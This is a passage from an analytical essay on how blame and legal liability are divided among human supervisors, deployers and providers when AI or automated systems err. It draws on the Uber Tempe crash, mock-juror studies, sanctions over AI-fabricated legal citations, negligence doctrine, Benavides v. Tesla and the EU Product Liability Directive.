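Prosecutors charged only the operator. The case against Uber went to Yavapai County because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a safety campaign with the company. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied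 that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Vasquez was better placed to prevent the harm than the payments supervisor was. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up, she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she probably had enough time to use them. But the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber relied on her attention as its main defence against a crash but did little to help her sustain it.

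The company also faced some consequences. It stopped testing on public roads nationwide the day after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and it closed its Tempe operation that May, when Vasquez lost her job. But the only criminal conviction was that of Vasquez, who was behind the wheel.

### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

Controlled experiments can show whether people blame the human more when everything else about an accident stays the same. In the best-known, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver, each either human or machine, killed a pedestrian. They asked participants how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

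In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene. The second kind resembles a missed error, because the backup driver was supposed to catch the main driver's mistake and didn't.

When only the backup made a mistake, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally. Across the cars with shared control, the average ratings were 53 for the human and 50 for the machine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. In the first study, of 786 people, being human added about 17 points to a driver's rating. In the second, of 382 people, it added about 13 points for a main driver and 22 for a backup. For comparison, when only one driver erred, making a mistake rather than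 driving correctly added 56 to 63 points.

These are the second study's ratings for crashes in which nobody corrected the main driver's mistake. The human figures are sums of the coefficients in the published regression.

| Car | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, machine is the backup | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives, human is the backup | 70 | 60 |
| Machine drives alone | – | 76 |

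The case in the middle row most resembles a supervised agent. The machine drove towards the pedestrian and the human failed to stop it, yet the human received about ten points more blame. The machine's rating combines blame for the car and for the company that made it, so the company also benefited from having a human in the car.

Awad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people blaming the machine less when it shares control with a human. A machine that drove alone received an average blame rating of 76, while one with a human backup received 60 for the same mistake. Ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the 16-point drop doesn't establish that people shifted that blame to the human. The result still partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, because people blamed the system less when a human was added who also made a mistake.

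Being the backup driver did not increase blame. The human backup was blamed slightly less than the human main driver, and in the first study the backup role made no clear difference. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed the machine less.

In the third study, 586 people judged crashes in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The gap in blame between human and machine was no longer statistically significant, even when both chose wrongly. The effect may therefore depend on how obvious the right action was. A supervisor who approves an ambiguous payment might get more sympathy than one who misses an error that seems obvious in hindsight.

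The participants read short stories and knew exactly who had made a mistake. In a real case, an observer first has to decide who made one. Most people would probably count the payments supervisor's approval of a fraudulent payment as a mistake, even though the evidence of fraud was in an email she couldn't open.

### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Radiologists work alongside AI systems that flag possible abnormalities on scans, and missing one can lead to a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on such cases in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers divided them into five groups and varied whether the radiologist in the account had used AI and whether it had found the abnormality.

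When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of the mock jurors found against the radiologist, according to AZmed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that missing something the AI flagged could be worse for radiologists than missing something with no AI involved. Harsher judgement is reasonable in one respect, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has had more help than one who never received it. But frequent false alarms make an AI's correct warnings easier to dismiss, and jurors may not think of that on their own.

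AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who saw the AI's error rates were less inclined to judge the radiologist harshly for disagreeing with it. If the same holds for people who supervise AI agents, a deployer that measures its agent's error rates before an incident could give an investigator or a court useful context.

In the version closest to a missed error, the AI and the radiologist both missed the abnormality. Code & Cure, a podcast on medical AI, says the result offered the physician "little protection". Jurors apparently did not think a human could be forgiven for missing a bleed because a specialised system had missed it too. This fits Elish's argument, since the machine's failure did little to shield the nearest human from blame. However, it isn't evidence that the AI's presence increased the blame on the radiologist,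 as it did when the AI was right.

#### How the review was organised

In March 2026, Bernstein and another group of colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* on the order in which radiologists read scans and see AI results. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors, in two groups, considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. One group was told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and the other that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

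The injury was the same in both versions, but the second reading reduced the radiologist's perceived liability. Penn State, where one of the researchers works, presents this as evidence that hospitals can influence liability through how they fit AI into a clinician's work. Hospitals and other deployers usually have more say over such procedures than the people who follow them, so how much a supervisor is blamed may depend partly on a procedure she didn't choose.

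A deployer may add a second reading because it looks careful, whether or not it catches more errors. The jurors judged an error that both workflows had missed, so their reaction isn't evidence of which one works better. AJMC (2026) also notes that the experiment can't predict the outcome of real cases. For missed errors, the most important question is whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, and according to the same article, nobody knows.

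#### When following the machine protects people

Experiments on treatment decisions suggest that agreeing with an AI system can sometimes reduce blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises American evidence that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI recommendation. The paper's own randomised trial tests whether the same is true in countries where court-appointed experts, not jurors, assess liability.

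*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an earlier American experiment from March 2020, in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people read about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard drug dose, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Varying the recommendation and the physician's response separately made it possible to distinguish between blame for departing from standard practice and blame for rejecting the AI's advice.

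This seems at first to conflict with the radiology result, in which a doctor who agreed with a mistaken AI gained little. The results may differ because the cancer system recommended a treatment, so the physician could point to its advice, whereas an AI that misses a bleed only fails to raise an alarm. The payments agent also proposes something specific, like the cancer system. But the supervisor's whole job is to check the proposal, so people might be less willing to accept "the agent recommended it" as an excuse from her than from a doctor who consulted the system as one source among several.

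If people do punish supervisors more for wrongly overruling an AI agent than for wrongly agreeing with it, supervisors have a reason to defer. For example, rejecting a correct payment would bring more blame than approving a bad one that the agent recommended. Fear of blame could then increase the number of missed errors, which companies often appoint supervisors to reduce.

### Does blame gather on the nearest human?

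The experiments best support a narrower version of Elish's claim. When a machine and a human both appear to have failed, people tend to blame the human more, and they blame the machine and its maker less than if no human had been there. When only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed it as much as they would have blamed a person, so the experiments don't support a general habit of blaming humans for whatever machines do.

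Even this narrower claim is bad for supervisors, because any error in work they were appointed to approve will almost certainly seem partly their fault. If a supervisor with 42 seconds to review each payment approves a fraudulent one, both the supervisor and the agent appear to have failed, whereas only the agent would have failed if it had sent the payment without asking anyone.

Awad and colleagues recall that after the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died in a crash in 2016, the press spread a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. NHPR mentions another Tesla driver, whose car ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged him in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case involving a partly automated car. These cases, like Tempe, fit the pattern of blame falling on the human. But people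 tend to remember famous cases because they illustrate something, so these cases can't establish how often that happens.

The Amazon story partly reverses the pattern. The newspaper headline that Elish cites from after Three Mile Island blamed human error, whereas many of the headlines about Kiro blamed the AI, and Amazon insisted on a human cause. Journalists may now find a misbehaving agent more newsworthy than a careless engineer. A company explaining an outage to customers, a prosecutor choosing whom to charge and a safety board looking for lessons also have different reasons to emphasise one cause over another. In Tempe, the NTSB listed Uber's failings at length, while prosecutors considering the same facts charged only the operator.

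Blame probably also depends on what observers know about the supervisor's position, and researchers could test this cheaply. They could describe the $48,000 payment to two groups of mock jurors, telling one group only that the supervisor approved it and also telling the other about the 42 seconds, the missing email and the 600 payments a day. If the extra facts reduced the share who blamed her from about 73% to 60%, a study with some 200 people per group would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A larger drop would suggest that review records could change who gets blamed. If blame didn't drop, supervisors would have reason to doubt that a good record would protect them from anyone except a trained investigator.

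## Who is liable after harm

Anyone who wants compensation from the payments supervisor, her employer or the provider needs a legal claim against that specific party, because blame alone doesn't make someone liable. Each claim depends on different facts.

In the invented case, the company loses money first, because it sent its own funds to a thief. It may still owe the supplier $48,000, since paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to someone else. In 2018 an American appeals court considered a similar case, in which a car dealer had wired more than $700,000 to a hacker posing as another dealer. The court sent the case back to the trial court to determine which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. Other missed errors mainly hurt outsiders, such as a job applicant or a pedestrian, who had no say in whether anyone used the agent.

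### The supervisor and her employer

An outsider suing the supervisor for negligence would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care, that she acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have in her position, and that this caused their loss. A duty of care is doubtful here because courts are reluctant to let people sue strangers over purely financial losses. Carelessness would also be hard to prove, because a reasonable person with 42 seconds and no access to the email would probably have approved the payment too.

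An outsider harmed by an error that a supervisor missed would usually sue the company rather than the supervisor, because the company has more money. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The supervisor also remains liable in principle.

Vicarious liability requires a negligent employee. If the supervisor did everything a reasonable person could and still missed the error, the company isn't vicariously liable for her, and the agent's mistakes can't count instead because it isn't an employee. A company that equips its supervisor poorly therefore strengthens her defence and weakens this particular claim against itself. Some scholars, including Mihailis Diamantis, would close this gap by treating algorithms like employees. Gardhouse and colleagues cite his "labor model" of corporate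 liability. Without such a change, the outsider has to show that the company itself was careless in how it organised the review.

### Lawyers who sign without checking

Courts have been stricter with lawyers who file documents containing cases or quotations that an AI system made up. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents from 35 countries. Most involve ordinary chatbots, but the lawyers who file these documents do much the same job as an agent's supervisor, because they put their names to what a system proposes.

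A lawyer's duty doesn't depend on who or what made the mistake. According to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the attorneys broke the rules by signing and filing briefs that contained fabrications, and the same rules apply however a brief is written. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

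Two rulings in the spring of 2026 extended the consequences to senior lawyers. In *Hill v. Workday*, decided in the Northern District of California on 28 April, the judge fined a law firm's owner $1,001 after another lawyer filed a brief citing law that didn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare because the judge punished him mainly for failing to oversee someone else. According to Realtid's *AI-hallucineringar skakar juridiken*, he admitted that he hadn't reviewed the brief, although it bore his name and he had read the AI supplier's warning about errors. The ruling itself also concerned his failure to respond to court orders or appear, so the fine doesn't clearly show what penalty courts think poor supervision alone deserves.

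The judge looked at the firm as well as its lawyers. According to the order, quoted in *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* (Berman, 2026), a firm's silence or lack of policy "does not immunize it; it implicates it". The judge was also concerned that the owner had described more training for his staff but no new procedure for checking citations himself.

The English High Court issued the second ruling, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), on 22 May. A junior lawyer had used an AI tool to draft a letter that quoted a fabricated version of an insolvency rule. The judge looked up the real rule and asked whether AI had been involved, and the firm sent a second misleading letter. Mondaq's *Who Bears The Risk?* reports that a partner and a senior associate admitted inadequate supervision but said they hadn't known their colleague was using AI. The firm's records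 included 59 pages of the colleague's exchanges with the tool. According to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*, the court publicly admonished the firm and both senior lawyers.

Lack of time seems, at most, to reduce the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, so his candour may have helped as much as the short notice. In another case, a partner blamed a contract attorney and the junior lawyer who was meant to supervise that attorney. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction With a Twist* explains that her defence failed because the signer can't delegate the duty to check.

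The signer's rule shouldn't apply directly to the payments supervisor, because she can't stop the queue, whereas a lawyer can refuse to sign, ask the court for more time or take fewer cases. The rule for managers transfers better. Neither the Californian owner nor the English partner wrote the false text, but both had enough authority to make sure that somebody checked it, and the finance director is in a similar position. Such duties should have limits, though. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope".

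### Was the company careless?

Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect safety. The best-known attempt to define the difference comes from an American case of 1947, which happened to be about human oversight. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank, and the employee who should have been aboard had been away since the previous afternoon. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner had to take a precaution if

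B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. He concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

A company can apply the same test to its review of payments. If it adds five supervisors at $300 a day each, B is $1,500 a day. Suppose each missed error costs $500 on average. The right side of the formula is the expected loss that the precaution avoids, which depends on what the company would otherwise do. The error counts below come from the illustrative curve used to set review times.

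| Precaution | Compared with | Extra cost per day | Loss avoided per day | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six supervisors check everything for four minutes | One supervisor checks everything in haste | $1,500 | $3,420 | Yes |
| Six supervisors check everything for four minutes | One supervisor checks the 105 riskiest | $1,500 | $1,300 | No |
| One supervisor checks the 105 riskiest | One supervisor checks everything in haste | The filter | $2,120 | Yes, if the filter costs less than that |

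The test therefore favours selective review. A company that has one supervisor glance at all 600 payments is careless by this standard, but it can fix this without hiring anyone by using a filter to choose which payments the supervisor reviews. Once the filter works, hiring five more supervisors would prevent only 2.6 more errors a day.

The answer is less certain than it looks in the table. The extra supervisors are worth hiring, even compared with selective review, if the average error costs more than about $580. If one error in 600 were a $48,000 fraud and the rest cost $500 each, the average would be close to that threshold. At 12 errors a day, that is one fraud every 50 working days. A company that had not yet recorded a large fraud could easily get the average wrong.

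Negligence cases usually depend on whether a specific precaution would have prevented the harm, so a claimant doesn't have to argue for more staff, either. For the forged email, that precaution might be a phone call to every supplier who changes bank details. Fifteen ten-minute calls a day would use about $107 of a supervisor's time. Stopping one $48,000 fraud every 450 working days would cover that cost, so a company that never made the calls would be hard to defend.

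Courts seldom do this arithmetic openly, and American juries are normally told only that a party had to use reasonable care. The formula also measures carelessness towards other people, so it doesn't make a company liable for losing its own money. If the company seeks to recover that money from a provider, though, a court may reduce the amount if the company was careless too.

### Why the formula may fit AI oversight badly

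The payments example works because the company can put a price on each precaution. But in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, Htin argues that B, the burden of taking precautions, is largely undefined when people oversee AI systems.

His main example is a hospital that uses AI to find tumours doctors would miss. Such a system may rely on patterns of pixels that the human eye can't detect. A doctor can't verify its findings by looking at the same scan, however hard they try, so B "effectively approaches infinity". Similarly, developers can't inspect a neural network with billions of parameters line by line to make sure it never fails in an unusual case.

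Htin thinks courts will rely on hindsight, inferring from the accident itself that somebody failed to take a precaution. Judges are prone to this in any negligence case, but when a bolt breaks, an engineer can often examine it and explain what a competent professional should have foreseen. After an AI system fails, even its developers may not know why. The probability of harm is also uncertain, since many failures stay hidden in companies' internal logs or behind non-disclosure agreements.

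The argument is convincing for tasks in which the human can't detect what the machine detects. But the formula is still useful when B is infinite for one precaution. The law shouldn't require that precaution, but a claimant can propose another, such as testing the tumour detector on scans where doctors later confirmed the diagnosis. The payments supervisor can check a bank account by telephone without understanding the agent. For her work, P and L are harder to estimate than B, because large frauds are rare.

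Htin wants to keep negligence rather than adopt strict liability, under which a claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness, because he thinks strict liability for remote risks would discourage innovation. He prefers to replace the vague burden of taking precautions with steps a court can verify. Deployers would have to design reviews around human abilities, for example by asking a judge to write down reasons before seeing a risk score, and to train people on how the system fails. Developers would have to follow a recognised technical standard, and a court would presume them negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show they had followed it. Both would monitor systems in use and report failures, which would gradually improve estimates of the probability of harm.

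This would give companies clearer instructions, but Htin goes too far in saying that skipping cheap design steps would make a breach "mathematically evident" after a serious harm. The court would still need to know how likely the harm had been and whether the steps would have prevented it.

### When a review breaks the chain to the provider

A provider will often argue that the human reviewer's mistake broke the chain of causation, meaning that the reviewer, not the product, caused the harm. In American and English law, another person's later mistake doesn't normally break the chain if it was foreseeable, and it is unsurprising when a tired reviewer misses an error. If the provider designed the agent on the assumption that a human would catch its mistakes, it should have considered the risk that the human would miss one.

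The provider's argument is stronger when the reviewer's decision was better informed and more deliberate. Suppose the payments screen had shown "This account is unconfirmed. Telephone the supplier before paying", and the supervisor had read the warning, had time to call and approved the payment anyway. A court might well decide that she and her employer were mainly or wholly to blame. The provider's case would be stronger still if she had been working with the fraudster. If the warning was missing, or the software labelled the change "low risk", her approval is weak evidence of who caused the loss.

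In intermediate cases, a court may divide the fault between the provider and the deployer. Even if the deployer ignored an instruction to allow four minutes per payment, the provider could hardly claim that it did not expect rushed reviews if its software had recorded thousands of approvals that took 42 seconds each.

AI providers may try to borrow a partial defence from drug makers. Under the American "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug can usually satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. But the rule concerns warnings, so it wouldn't excuse a badly designed agent merely because a professional had approved its output. It also fits poorly when a supervisor can't see the evidence, because she isn't well informed about the decision she is approving.

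Providers can be liable on other grounds too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a separate case against the company in the *Hill* lawsuit, a federal judge in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims in 2024 on the theory that Workday's screening software made it an agent of the employers who used it. Workday had argued that employers, not Workday, controlled the hiring. The judge did not decide whether the discrimination claims were true.

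### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

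McGee made several serious mistakes. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts that he was using Autopilot on a kind of road where Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use it, and had pressed the accelerator until the car was well above the 45 mph limit. But the car had let him use Autopilot there. It had also shut Autopilot off 23 times in three months because he ignored warnings to pay attention, including once on the trip that ended in the crash. Each time, he could switch it back on after shifting into park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

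Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. In August 2025 the jury found that both his negligence and a defect in the car were legal causes, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett explains. It assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

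It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most American states, a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. The payments company resembles the driver more than the bystander, because it chose the agent and arranged the supervision. If it sued the provider and a jury found it two-thirds at fault, it might recover a third of its loss in some states and nothing in many others.

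The plaintiffs' complaints about the car could easily apply to AI agents too. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs called the car defective because it didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. A payments agent might similarly lack a restriction on changing bank details, a way to detect that its supervisor has stopped reading, or a block on payments to unconfirmed accounts.

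The Chamber and its co-signatories reply that no car available in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving, and that extra safety features have drawbacks. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane, for example, could make a car stop for imaginary threats and be hit from behind. They fear that manufacturers will leave out new safety technology if adding one feature makes them liable for omitting others. Agents involve similar trade-offs, since a payments agent that blocks too many honest suppliers isn't useful. But industry practice is not always a reliable guide to what is reasonable. Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners should have carried working radios although most of the industry didn't, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

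The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group also supporting Tesla, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability, so the jury made no specific finding about Tesla's moral culpability. It cites a recent Florida appeals decision that refused punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts, and argues that the award exceeds Florida's statutory cap. If the Foundation's argument succeeded, Tesla would still owe the $42.6 million.

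In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs replied that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the division of fault may yet change.

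### California's ban on blaming the machine

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that a chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Under AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability in a civil case by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

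This applies to both providers and deployers, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. A claimant must still prove their case, and a defendant can dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that its conduct caused the harm.

AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence that somebody else was at fault. A provider can't argue that the payments agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the supervisor should have stopped it. Lawyers who can no longer blame the agent have more reason to blame the supervisor, whose name is on the approval. Her employer gains less from blaming her when an outsider sues, because it is vicariously liable for her negligence. Evidence about her working conditions would then matter a great deal, since she and the provider would dispute whether she could have caught the error.

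### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts haven't settled this question. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the provider was careless. Nannini and colleagues list the Directive among the laws that agent providers must follow alongside the AI Act.

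Under the Directive, a provider's liability to an injured person isn't reduced when a third party, such as a human reviewer, also contributed to the harm. It may be reduced only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. If a hospital's agent orders ten times the right dose because of a software defect and a nurse approves the order, the patient can claim full compensation from the provider. The provider can then recover a share from the hospital if national law allows. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla had to pay compensation only for its own 33% share.

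Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. So neither the payments company nor its supplier can use it to recover the $48,000. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects would normally have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

Claimants also get help with evidence. A court can order a provider to disclose relevant material, such as logs, and presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court must also presume that the AI caused the harm if its complexity makes this excessively difficult to explain and the claimant shows that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The provider can try to rebut this presumption. Htin describes the rule slightly more broadly, without these limits.

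The Directive concerns providers and others who supply products, so it does little about deployers that organise reviews badly. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, then withdrew it in 2025. A claim that a hospital gave its nurses too little time for reviews therefore depends on each country's negligence rules.

### Contracts between provider and deployer

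For losses like the $48,000, the contract usually matters more than any of these rules. American courts generally don't let a business use negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses from a supplier when a contract between them covers the subject. The courts expect the parties to have settled the matter themselves.

Software contracts often cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if the provider were entirely at fault. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and some require the customer to have a human check the output. If that person misses an error, the provider can argue that the customer broke its promise to review the agent's work.

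In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. A deployer might agree to indemnify the provider for any harm that follows from an approved action. If an outsider then sued the provider, the deployer could end up paying the whole claim. A careful deployer would limit its promise to errors its staff could have seen. It might also ask the provider to indemnify it when the software hides evidence or carries out an action that the supervisor rejected.

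These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. Benavides's family hadn't signed anything with Tesla, so no cap in a contract with the driver could have limited their claim. The new Directive also prevents providers from using contracts to avoid liability to injured people. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms. But a payments company that signs a provider's standard form without reading it can't rely on a court to do that.

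### Whether the supervisor pays in the end

A company that has to bear the loss may try to recover some of it from the supervisor. In a 1957 English case, a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked with him. The employer's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the employer's name and won. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. Employees rely more on that agreement than on the law for protection, because the legal principle that an employer can recover such losses from an employee survives.

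Some places protect employees better. California requires employers to cover employees' necessary losses from doing their job, including the cost of defending a lawsuit by an outsider. German courts don't make an employee pay for slight negligence. They divide the loss when the negligence is moderate, and usually reserve full liability for gross negligence or intent. Under the German approach, a supervisor who missed one forged account in a day of 600 payments would probably owe little or nothing, while one who approved every payment without looking might owe a great deal.

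Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the policy. American general liability policies commonly cover employees for accidents they cause at work, but mainly for injuries and property damage. Directors' and officers' insurance might pay for the finance director's lawyer but not for one representing the employee who supervised the agent. A crime policy may cover payments to fraudsters, often up to a fairly low limit and sometimes only if someone confirmed the new bank details by telephone. A company that stopped making these calls to save time could have to bear the loss itself.

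Insurers are also reconsidering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Htin hopes that insurers will instead encourage care by charging less to companies that take precautions, and that their claims data will help establish what reasonable care involves. This would help supervisors only if insurers asked how many payments each supervisor reviews and what she can see, not just whether a human approves the payments.

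Indemnity and insurance can protect the supervisor's savings but not her job, and they wouldn't undo a criminal conviction like the one after Uber's crash in Tempe. The company could say in her assignment record that it will pay for her defence and won't seek to recover losses from her unless she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The company can easily promise this before the agent starts work, whereas after a $48,000 fraud she would be in a poor position to ask.

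## Whether supervisors should be held responsible, and whether it helps

A company that promises not to recover its losses from the payments supervisor still has to decide how to treat her. It could reprimand her for the $48,000 payment, mention it in her annual review, or do nothing. A reprimand might be right because she deserves it, or because it would make her and her colleagues more careful. Either reason can hold without the other. A threat of dismissal could frighten people into catching more errors but still be unfair, and a deserved reprimand might not make anyone more careful.

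### When a supervisor deserves blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, which Matthias groups together as "control". The person must have been able to act differently in a way that would have mattered. They must also have known what they were doing and what it might lead to. Someone who didn't know but could have found out by taking reasonable care also meets this second condition, so people can't escape blame by not looking.

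The supervisor's lack of information is her best excuse. Even with reasonable care, she wouldn't have discovered that the account belonged to a thief, because she couldn't open the email. Lack of time can excuse her too, but only for errors that take longer to find than the 42 seconds she had. If the screen had shown an invoice for $4,800 beside a payment of $48,000, she would have had time to notice. Lack of authority excuses her only for payments she couldn't stop. Suppose she had suspected that the same thief had changed other suppliers' details. She couldn't have stopped payments in a colleague's queue without a pause button, so she wouldn't deserve blame for them. But she could have rejected the $48,000 payment, so the missing button doesn't excuse that one.

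The shortages therefore excuse particular errors, and an investigator has to match each error to what she lacked.

Some of her replies may be justifications rather than excuses. Baum and colleagues explain that someone offering a justification denies that the conduct was wrong, while someone offering an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies being to blame. "I was exhausted by the 412th payment" is an excuse. "My manager told me to clear the queue, and spreading my time evenly was the best way to do it" is an attempt at justification. If that justification holds, the company should expect the next supervisor to do the same, and should change the instruction.

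One could object that she is to blame because she agreed to review 600 payments a day, just as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink before driving, even though he may have had no control over his car when it crashed. This would be persuasive if she had known the figures, could easily have refused, and had not raised concerns. It is much less persuasive if she agreed to review 200 and the number grew, or if refusing would have cost her the job. The finance director also made an earlier choice, with more information and more alternatives.

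Her job title doesn't settle whether she is responsible either. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that a duty that comes with a role is necessary but not sufficient for liability, and that the same holds for moral accountability where an organisation has assigned its duties properly. An investigator can tell from the title "payments supervisor" whom to ask about approvals, but not what she could have done.

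### Who should answer

An AI agent can't take responsibility in the supervisor's place. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework based on interviews with people who work on AI, argues that holding an agent accountable leaves the process incomplete, because the agent can't understand or internalise consequences. Responsibility therefore falls on the supervisor who signs off on the agent's work, the deployer, the provider, or nobody.

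#### The person who signs

A signature is useful because other people can rely on it without repeating the work. Someone crossing a bridge can't check the engineer's calculations, and if they are wrong, it doesn't help that the engineer was busy. If professionals could always plead lack of time, people could rely on their signatures much less. Personal responsibility also gives professionals a reason to refuse bad work, and their refusal may be the only thing that stops an employer from cutting corners.

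Holding professionals responsible for work they approve assumes that they are free to refuse it. The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers from signing plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control, so an engineer who signs such plans anyway can fairly be held responsible for them. The payments supervisor isn't free to refuse. A company that wants to hold her responsible in the same way has to give her the right to withhold her approval.

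#### The deployer

The company set her working conditions and could have foreseen that the work wouldn't fit in the day. It also kept the money it saved by employing one supervisor instead of six, and it seems unfair to keep the savings from a rushed review while blaming the reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that "human oversight" could become a checkpoint where accountability exists only in name, because the work has been designed in a way that leaves people unable to exercise it.

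A weakness of holding the company responsible is that the finance director who set the workload may never have to answer for the error. A small firm may also know very little about the agent it bought. A florist who uses a standard bookkeeping agent can decide how much of its work to check, but has no realistic way to learn how often it mistakes forged emails for real ones.

#### The provider

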